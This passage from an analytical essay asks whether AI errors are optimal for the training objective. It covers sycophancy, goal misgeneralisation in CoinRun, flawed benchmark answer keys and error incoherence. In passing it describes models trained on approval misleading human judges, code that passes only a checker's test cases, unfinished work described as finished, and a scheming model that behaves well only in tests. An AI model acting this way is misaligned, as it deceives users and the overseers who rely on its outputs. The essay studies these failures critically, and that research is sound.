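A model could also learn sycophancy from text, without any reward for it. People often humour each other or give way to end an argument, and characters in stories play along. A model that predicts text might continue a conversation in the same way. Greenblatt guesses that when older models such as GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions, they were often doing something closer to role-playing than to seeking apparent success.

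Tang and colleagues provide some evidence from three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. One had only been pretrained, one was trained further to follow instructions, and one was trained further to reason. They gave in on 8%, 44% and 62% of the questions about stereotypes, respectively. On false facts, the pretrained version abandoned 25 of the 48 answers it first got right, the instruction-following version 53 of 63, and the reasoning version 51 of 63.

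Some sycophancy seems to come from pretraining and more from post-training, but the researchers warn against comparing the pretrained version directly with the others because it often repeated itself without responding to the user. The increase in post-training may not come from rewards, because a model can also learn to be agreeable from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced models' changes of answer to a training signal that rewards agreement over correctness. OpenAI said its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. That fits either explanation, because the signal could have been restraining a habit learned from text or the effect of another reward.

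Researchers could separate the effects of imitation and of a reward for approval by post-training copies of one pretrained model on the same examples, with and without the reward. If imitation mattered more, removing the reward would not be enough. Developers would also have to penalise unjustified agreement or choose different examples.

### "It only did what it was trained to do"

People sometimes defend a sycophantic answer by saying that the model only did what it was trained to do. This can be a good explanation. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much more when trained on approval than when trained on correctness, so the fault lies in the objective, which people chose and can change.

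A training objective that rewards the wrong answer doesn't excuse the error. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that customers like scales that read low, and sells one that shows 68 kg when a 70 kg person stands on it. The scale works as designed, but a nurse who uses it to calculate a dose will still get the dose wrong. Once we know about the design, we can blame the manufacturer rather than a faulty spring, but the reading is still unacceptable.

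For some requests, it is reasonable to say that the customers and the users who liked the new GPT-4o got what they wanted. Someone who asks for a cheerful birthday message may be the best judge of whether it is cheerful enough. But people who approve of a false date usually do so because they believe it, and would change their minds if they knew it was false. Wen and colleagues paid their judges more for judging correctly, so the answers that fooled the judges did not give them what they wanted.

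The defence also confuses two meanings of "trained to do", which can refer to what the reward favoured or to what the developers intended. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the April update failed to do what the company intended, even if it did well on the combined reward.

The claim that the reward favoured a wrong answer needs evidence. A model may give a wrong answer that also scores badly on its training objective, because it has not learned the task properly or has learned to pursue something else.

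## How can one tell whether an error is optimal for the training objective?

An error is optimal for an objective if a system with the same information and limits could not score better overall by avoiding it. Researchers can check this by comparing the model with a computed optimum, by changing the objective and retraining, or by comparing the scores the objective gives to the wrong and right answers. They need to know the objective to use any of these methods, and developers usually train a chatbot on several objectives.

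### Which objective?

Each stage of training scores answers differently, so each can favour a different kind of error.

| What training scores | An error that can score well |
|---|---|
| Imitation of text (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning) | Repeating a common misconception |
| People's approval | Agreeing with a user who is wrong |
| An automatic check | Writing a program that handles only the checker's test cases |
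| Approval from another language model | Describing unfinished work so that it looks finished |

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts lists, and the model writes one that only prints the correct results for the five lists the checker uses. The checker gives it full marks. A person who read the code would give it a low mark. Pretraining would also make such a program improbable, because few programmers write one.

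Judging the model by its last stage of training doesn't solve the problem. If that stage consisted of mathematics and programming tasks, it may have left a false belief about Australia untouched, and the reward for correct programs can't explain why the model holds that belief. Outsiders also often don't know which rewards the developers used or how much weight each one had.

### Does a model pursue its reward?

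Even a researcher who knows the training objective can't assume that the trained model pursues it. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system but doesn't usually become its goal.

Suppose people train a cleaning robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. These computations are about rubbish rather than the button, so Turner expects the robot to end up pursuing clean floors. He would call it a "reward optimizer" only if it got a lot of reward and reliably chose reward over the task when it could have only one. Such a robot would press the button itself and leave the rubbish.

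One objection is that training selects for systems that get high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours robots that go to red objects as strongly as it favours robots that go to bins.

Turner adds that reinforcement learning has been proven to find the best behaviour only under conditions that real training doesn't meet, since no real system tries everything. So if a model never tried a particular way of cheating during training, the reward can't have reinforced it, however well it would have scored.

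A reader of the essay replied that its title doesn't distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained system optimises. The algorithm does push reward up, whatever the system's goals are. This reply seems right, and it is enough to justify scoring outputs by the training objective, because an output can score well or badly whether or not the model aims for a high score. The reply doesn't show that a model will keep scoring well in new situations.

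Turner later limited his argument to a family of methods that adjust behaviour directly in response to reward. He also acknowledged that a language model may already have thoughts about reward from pretraining, which later training could strengthen. Researchers would need experiments to find out how often this happens.

### Comparing a model with a computed optimum

On an artificial task, researchers can calculate the best possible predictions and see how close a model comes. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

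In one task, the network receives a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. During training, every series comes from one of a fixed set of urns. Two strategies are sensible. A memorising predictor treats the balls as coming from one of the training urns and works out which, while a generalising predictor allows for any mixture in the urn and relies on the colours drawn so far.

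Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. The table shows the probability that each predictor gives to red after 20 draws.

| Source of the balls | Red balls drawn | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training urn, 20% red | 4 of 20 | 20% | 23% |
| New urn, 50% red | 10 of 20 | 20% | 50% |

The memorising predictor does as well as any predictor can on the training urns. On the new urn it is badly wrong, and more draws would only raise the probability it assigns to the draws coming from the 20% urn. A network that made this error would be doing what its training objective favoured.

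Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of urns and the length of training. With few urns, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised early in training and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran similar experiments with two other tasks, fitting lines to points and classifying items.

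The generalising phase is puzzling, because memorising almost always gives a lower training loss. The researchers explain it by a preference for simple solutions. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, while the generalising one needs only a short rule. They treat the network as weighing the two predictors by this formula, where *N* is the amount of training:

log odds of memorising = γ × *N*^(1−α) × (loss saved by memorising) − (penalty for its extra complexity)

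The network's prediction is then a weighted average of the two predictors. Suppose γ is 1, α is ½, memorising saves 0.1 and the penalty is 20. After 10,000 training steps the log odds are 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so the generalising predictor has almost all the weight. The log odds reach zero at 40,000 steps, where the two predictors have equal weight. By 90,000 steps they are +10, and the memorising predictor has almost all the weight. If more urns doubled the penalty and nothing else changed, the crossover would take four times as long, at 160,000 steps.

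The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor. They then fitted three numbers to the networks' behaviour: α, γ and one that sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity. The fitted model matched the networks closely, accounting for 97% of the variation on average in the line-fitting task. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than the number of urns, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

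But the complexity penalty is not part of the training objective, so a network that predicts 23% for the 20% urn is making an avoidable error if judged by the loss alone. Wurgaft and colleagues can call the network optimal only if they count its preference for simplicity as one of its limits. They accept this and say the useful question is under what assumptions a network is optimal.

Critics of optimal explanations of human behaviour object to this freedom. Wurgaft and colleagues have much less of it, because they know the loss and measured the complexity separately, but they still have some. For example, wider networks memorised more, and the model matched this with a smaller fitted penalty.

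The method also requires a short list of candidate strategies, and nobody can compute the best possible predictor of Internet text. A match with an optimum at one point in training also may not last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that a network's strategy can change later in training even if it seems stable.

Researchers can easily claim too much when they haven't computed the optimum. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave versions of DeepSeek and Qwen puzzles in which two of several variables determine an outcome. With few variables, the models usually tested one pair after another. With more, they tended to go through the evidence and eliminate pairs that didn't fit. Hu and colleagues call this a rational use of limited resources that emerged without any reward for saving effort. But they never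 calculated how much effort each strategy takes, so they can't tell whether the models switched at the right point. Their best statistical model of the choice of strategy, based on the number of variables and the amount of evidence, also fitted only loosely.

### Changing the objective

If an error exists because the objective favours it, changing the objective should change the error. Subich and colleagues used this test on GraphCast's blurred storms, and Wen and colleagues used it on misleading answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied it to overconfidence.

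Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual right-or-wrong reward:

reward = result − (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. With a stated confidence of 100%, the model scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.2 on average. With a stated confidence of 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. An answer with a probability *p* of being right scores at most *p*² on average, and it reaches that maximum only if the stated confidence is *p*. The model therefore still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

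Log loss, used in place of the Brier score, lacks this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would receive 0. On hard questions, this reward would therefore favour deliberate mistakes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

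| Reward in training | Correct | Calibration error | Correct on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model with the usual reward got 37% of the answers wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if it claimed to be certain every time. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and hardly changed accuracy, but a substantial calibration error remained on other tests.

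The experiment doesn't show that the usual reward favoured overconfidence. A reward of 1 or 0 ignores stated confidence, so an answer scores the same whether the model says it is 60% or 100% confident. The pretrained model was already overconfident, and the usual reward did not penalize this. An error can therefore disappear under a new objective even if it never increased the reward under the old one.

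The comparison is also flawed because the researchers asked the model with the usual reward to state its confidence only in the test, not during training. Some of the other model's improvement may therefore come from practice at stating its confidence. A cleaner experiment would have both models state their confidence in training and score it for only one of them.

### Scoring the wrong answer against the right one

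A more direct test is to work out whether the wrong answer scores better on the objective than the right one. The comparison should cover all the training cases that a change in the model's behaviour would affect, because a good rule can do badly in a single case, as shrinkage does with the heaviest apples.

The grammatical errors studied in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) suit this test well. The researchers trained a model with the architecture of Meta's OPT on 100 million words and checked it repeatedly on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each kind has 1,000 pairs of sentences, and each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. The model passes on a pair if its average loss per word is lower for the grammatical sentence.

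For 24 of the 67 kinds, the model leaned towards the ungrammatical sentences early in training and still did, on average, in the last part, though it had corrected this for one of the 24 by the end. The researchers think many of the model's grammatical distinctions, right and wrong, formed by about step 5,000 to 7,000 of 30,800.

Manna and colleagues compare "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". The problem appears only at the end, where the second sentence lacks an object. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. Manna and colleagues suggest that a network first learns which words follow which, roughly like a model that sees only pairs of neighbouring words. If those pairs favour the wrong continuation, they argue, the network gets stuck on the wrong prediction.

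They did not calculate whether a model with the lowest possible loss would make the same errors, but their figures allow a rough check. The word "about" makes the ungrammatical sentence 649 times as likely as the grammatical one. The next word, "to", reduces this ratio to about 216, because "to" follows "irritating" about three times as often as it follows "about". If the words "talk to" are equally likely in both sentences, the full stop determines which sentence is more probable. If half of all sentences that contain "is irritating to talk to" end there, a model would give the grammatical sentence a higher probability when it gave a full stop after "is about to talk to" a probability below about 0.23%.

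People almost never end a sentence there, so the true probability could easily be lower than that. If it is, learning it would reduce the pretraining loss and correct the error. So this error doesn't seem optimal for the training objective, although such sentences are so rare that correcting it would barely change the average loss.

The same check could give a different result for other pairs. The test also counts it as an error to prefer "Robert has gone to" to "Robert has saluted". "Has saluted" is so rare that even a perfect predictor might give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. The model's preference would then be optimal for its training objective, and the fault would lie in using probability to measure grammar. Manna and colleagues set aside five of the 24 kinds because the sentences were badly matched or odd in meaning, and five more because the model barely distinguished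 between the sentences. They judged that pairs of neighbouring words (triples in one case) explained 12 of the other 14, but they had not yet built the word-pair model that would test this.

Even when an error raises the loss, training may not have got stuck. The text may have contained too few examples, the network may have been too small, or training may have been too short. The model did worse overall than all five systems the researchers compared it with, including GPT-2, which had much more training, and a simple model that uses only the previous four words. Showing that training got stuck would require training the same network on the same text differently, for example with the sentences in another order, and reaching a lower loss without the errors. If longer training alone removed the errors, the network had only been learning slowly.

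### When the right goal and a wrong one score the same

Sometimes a correct behavior and an incorrect one score equally well on the training objective. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

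Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system, placed in new situations, competently pursues a goal that matched the objective only during training. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of 1,000 training levels, an agent that completes them all earns 1,000 rewards whether it has learned to "get the coin" or "run to the right". If the coin is then somewhere else, an agent that runs past it earns nothing. This behaviour is wrong by the ground truth and bad for the objective, but the training score could not have revealed the problem. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the reward alone would have expected it to go for the coin.

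Langosco and colleagues made training more varied by placing the coin at random in some of the levels, and the failure became less common as they did this in more levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

Later researchers tested whether the original agent seeks the coin at all. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. It may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained with another method, ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation, though it got the coin in only 65.42% of levels.

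Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the agent ask a supervisor for help, which improved its performance. But methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask only asked for help after the agent had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, which would leave these methods unable to detect that the coin had moved and the agent needed help.

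### Accidental patterns in the training data

Language models can pick up accidental patterns in the same way. Developers assemble post-training data from many collections of examples, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn whatever else the examples in a collection have in common.

When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It answered no all 20 times to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?", and they found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. A reward for correct sums would not favour such answers.

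To find the causes of errors like this, they studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is all public. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training examples included about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correctly rejected the claim. As with the coin, two rules fit these examples equally well: deny false claims about inventions, or deny every claim about an invention phrased this way.

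Murray and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of examples. Removing the false claims or adding questions about true ones made the models less likely to reject true inventions. All of these models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. This experiment is much stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern in the data, because changing the supposed cause changed the error.

Other habits fit the training examples better than they fit users' requests. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formal language by writing code that nobody asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single collection of programming tasks. Expecting code after "elucidate" improves a model's predictions on those examples, at least until the model learns to tell from the rest of the request whether the user wants code.

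Making a model larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. The smallest version of Tülu 3 learned the patterns most consistently, but the two larger versions learned them too. Murray and colleagues also found unsuitable responses in every commercial model they tested. They used an automated search for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter one. Adding Anthropic's standard instructions for its Claude models made the failures much less common.

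A habit can also do well in one stage of training and badly in the next. In one collection of math problems in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, 23% of the questions use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math collections. In the same collection, 65% of the answers do the algebra with SymPy, a Python library. Tülu 3 can't run SymPy, so when it imitates these answers it sometimes invents the library's output.

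When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. Writing SymPy code imitates the fine-tuning examples well, so it suits the fine-tuning objective. The final stage of training rewarded correct answers in mathematics, which should have discouraged the model from inventing the code's output, but it continued to do so. The researchers found no rule that predicted which of the habits they followed grew stronger in the later stages and which grew weaker. An evaluator who judged Tülu 3 only by its final reward could see that the invented output was a mistake, but would need the fine-tuning examples to find its source.

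## When does comparison with the correct answer mislead?

An evaluator who compares a model's outputs with the correct answers doesn't need to know which objectives the developers used. But the answer key may be wrong, or the evaluator may have chosen the wrong kind of truth to compare with. Even an accurate comparison shows only that an answer was wrong, but people often draw conclusions from it about what the model can do or is trying to achieve.

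### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads the description of a bug and changes the code to fix it. The answer key is a set of automated tests that the changed program must pass. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and AI companies widely used it to report their progress.

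OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required some detail that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a program that did the same job with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

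The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. But the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong programs, because o3 would usually have passed such tests.

A mistake in the answer key can look like a systematic error in the model, and the better the model, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from the key. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 10 of them. A model that answers 60 questions correctly, including six of those 10, will have 46 answers marked wrong, six of them unfairly. A model that is always right will have 10 marked wrong, all unfairly, and they will be the same 10 each time the evaluator repeats the test.

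A faulty answer key can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, so success on a faulty problem may only show that a model remembers the key.

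OpenAI recommended a different set, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks.

Mathematics has clearer answers than programming, but expert mathematicians also make mistakes in answer keys. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports a higher final figure of 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

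Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. The old answer key was therefore still reasonable for comparing models, but it was a poor measure of how often they were wrong.

### Which truth?

Suppose a bent coin lands on heads 60% of the time, but people who write about its flips mention heads 75% of the time, perhaps because it feels more natural to write. A model that continues a story the way people write should say "heads" 75% of the time. If a user asks for the chance of heads, the model should say 60%. If a user wants to bet on the next flip, the model should say "heads" every time, which will be right 60% of the time. Saying "heads" at random 60% of the time would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

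*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to distinguish these three targets and argues that researchers often confuse them. For example, some studies treat the probability that a model will produce an answer as its confidence in that answer. But if a model is 60% confident in a birth date and has no better candidate, it should give that date every time and express its doubt in words.

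Wagner and Abend also criticise an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala for assuming that models should produce answers with calibrated probabilities. This criticism applies better to chatbots than to models that have only been pretrained, whose objective is to match the training text.

What people write can differ from the facts for innocent reasons. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to mention that a banana is yellow.

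In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave several open models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave "heads" a higher probability than "tails". This is a systematic error compared with a fair coin, but it may accurately describe how people write. Some of the models use one token for "heads" but two for "tails", which suggests that "tails" is less common in text. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites research in which people started over 80% of their made-up coin sequences with heads.

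However, the way people write explains only some of the models' errors. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the stated figure. Someone who has just written that a coin lands on heads 10% of the time will probably report tails next, so these models were probably bad at predicting text too. Seeing three example flips reduced the error considerably, though 100 did not remove it completely. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of what remained to the models' priors, because the models adjusted to new flips in roughly the right way.

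In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Llama-3 produced heads on all 660 flips at low and normal randomness settings. If the task had been to guess the result of a fair coin, always answering heads would have been as good as any other strategy, since they are all right half the time. But the instruction was to flip a coin, and always producing heads fails at that task. As in the dispute over visual illusions, the evaluator has to decide what the system should be estimating before calling its output an error.

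### Predicting bad chess moves

A chess program normally looks for the move most likely to win. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe one called Maia that predicts the move a person would play. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. The versions cover ratings from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525.

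Suppose that in a certain position, 60% of players rated 1100 take a pawn and lose their queen. The version of Maia trained to predict the moves of players at that level should predict the capture. The capture is a blunder, but the better Maia has learned its task, the more reliably it will choose that move.

The researchers tested whether ordinary chess programs could predict human moves equally well. Versions of Stockfish, then the computer world champion, matched between 33% and 41% of the moves. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The Maia versions matched between 46% and 53%, and each did best on players close in level to those it had learned from.

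Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look weakened it but did not make it play like a weak person. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the strongest version best predicted players at almost every level. Two players can therefore lose equally often while making quite different mistakes. Letting Maia look ahead lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

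Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes, though both predicted good moves more accurately. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still used Maia as the baseline to improve on. An evaluator who compared Maia's choices only with the best moves would rank it below Stockfish and overlook that a coach could use it to find positions where a pupil is likely to make a mistake.

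### What a wrong answer shows about ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, what a system is capable of, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A student can pass an exam by cheating without understanding the subject, or fail from nerves despite understanding it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence, but seldom whether its failure shows a lack of it. They consider this a form of anthropocentric bias, the habit of applying human standards to models without good reason.

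A 2022 study tested people and language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, where a verb may be a long way from its subject. People were better than the models at choosing between singular and plural verbs, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the people had faced.

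The examples may have taught the models the skill rather than revealed that they already had it. But the same could be true of the people's training, so the original comparison was unfair either way.

Limited computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It was told that someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars, and it had to say what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

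Sometimes a model answers wrongly because of how it receives the question or has to give its answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". If a model receives the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", it can't see the letters directly, and its failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a test of whether models understand that people can hold false beliefs. A model that couldn't answer in the required format might still show this understanding in the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

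*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that current language models show no meaningful counterpart to the human distinction between knowing a grammar and using it. People who know the grammar still struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" because their time and working memory are limited, and each extra nested clause makes such a sentence harder. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles these sentences.

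This would be too strong as a general claim about models, because many models solve harder mathematics and science problems when they can reason for longer. But those results don't show that extra reasoning helps with grammar, and Lampinen gave his models examples rather than more time to reason.

Researchers may also explain away every failure, just as they can make almost any human error look optimal by choosing convenient assumptions. Someone who blames a failure on an obstacle should remove the obstacle, leave the rest of the problem unchanged and check whether the answers improve. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the network. Researchers did this with a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. They found that it had already developed a general method while answers it had memorised earlier were still spoiling its results on new sums.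 Finding such a method inside the network is much better evidence of a hidden ability than the possibility that an obstacle caused the errors.

### What a wrong answer shows about goals

Hägele and colleagues used comparisons with correct answers to study how very capable AI might fail. It might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might behave erratically, like a "hot mess". They treat systematic error, which they call bias, as the sign of the first kind of failure and variance as the sign of the second. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

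error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to the prospect of being disconnected.

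The clearest result was that errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into two halves by length, the longer answers were also less consistent, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent or slightly more so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

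In their blog post, the researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

Critics objected that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, is a poor measure of danger. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01, while another has 0.02 and 0.18. The second has an error-incoherence of 90%, compared with 50% for the first, but its squared bias is twice as large. A low score can also mislead, since a broken program that answers "B" to everything is perfectly consistent but isn't pursuing any goal. Some good strategies are also random. The best way to play rock, paper, scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose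 at random, which would look incoherent to an evaluator who expected the same move every time.

The critics also pointed out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability. It may also lack information, as the weather models that blur storms do. A model hiding a harmful goal might answer test questions correctly, and so show no bias until it had a chance to act.

Members of the team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and they revised the paper and blog post. They replied that they had studied what kind of error a model makes, which is a separate question from how much error it makes. If a model's failures vary from one attempt to the next, its copies are less likely to keep working towards the same wrong outcome. They added that a scheming model would count as biased, because it would consistently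 bring about something that people didn't want.

This reply is reasonable for failures that evaluators can observe, but it doesn't help with a model that behaves well only during tests. The measure also depends on the answer key, since a programming test that always rejects a correct solution adds to the model's apparent bias. The results are good evidence that errors become less consistent during long tasks, but weak evidence about whether more capable models will have dangerous goals.

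The revised paper by Hägele and colleagues also divides bias into two parts. One is the average difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other is the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. Suppose a courier firm trains a model to estimate delivery times and rewards it when customers like the estimate. A delivery takes 30 minutes, customers give the highest ratings to an estimate of 20, and the model says 22. Its error is:

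(22 − 20) + (20 − 30) = 2 − 10 = −8 minutes

More training could bring the estimate down to 20 minutes, which would remove the first part but increase the total error to 10 minutes. Comparing the estimate with the actual delivery time gives only the total error, so it can't show whether the error comes from failing to learn the objective or from the objective itself. The researchers believed that the second part was negligible in their own tasks. They worry that it will make up most of the error wherever developers choose a poor objective, because variance and the first part should shrink as models improve.

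### Harm to the person who relies on the answer

A customer who has to leave home in 25 minutes trusts the model's estimate that a parcel will arrive in 22, and misses it. The harm to the customer is the same whether the model earned a high reward for that estimate, could have given a better one in another format, or had learned a habit.

The firm can't measure this loss from the training objective alone. It has to compare the estimates with the actual arrival times and find out how late parcels affect the people waiting for them. Eight minutes matter a great deal to someone waiting for medicine, though they may not matter to someone who is at home all day.
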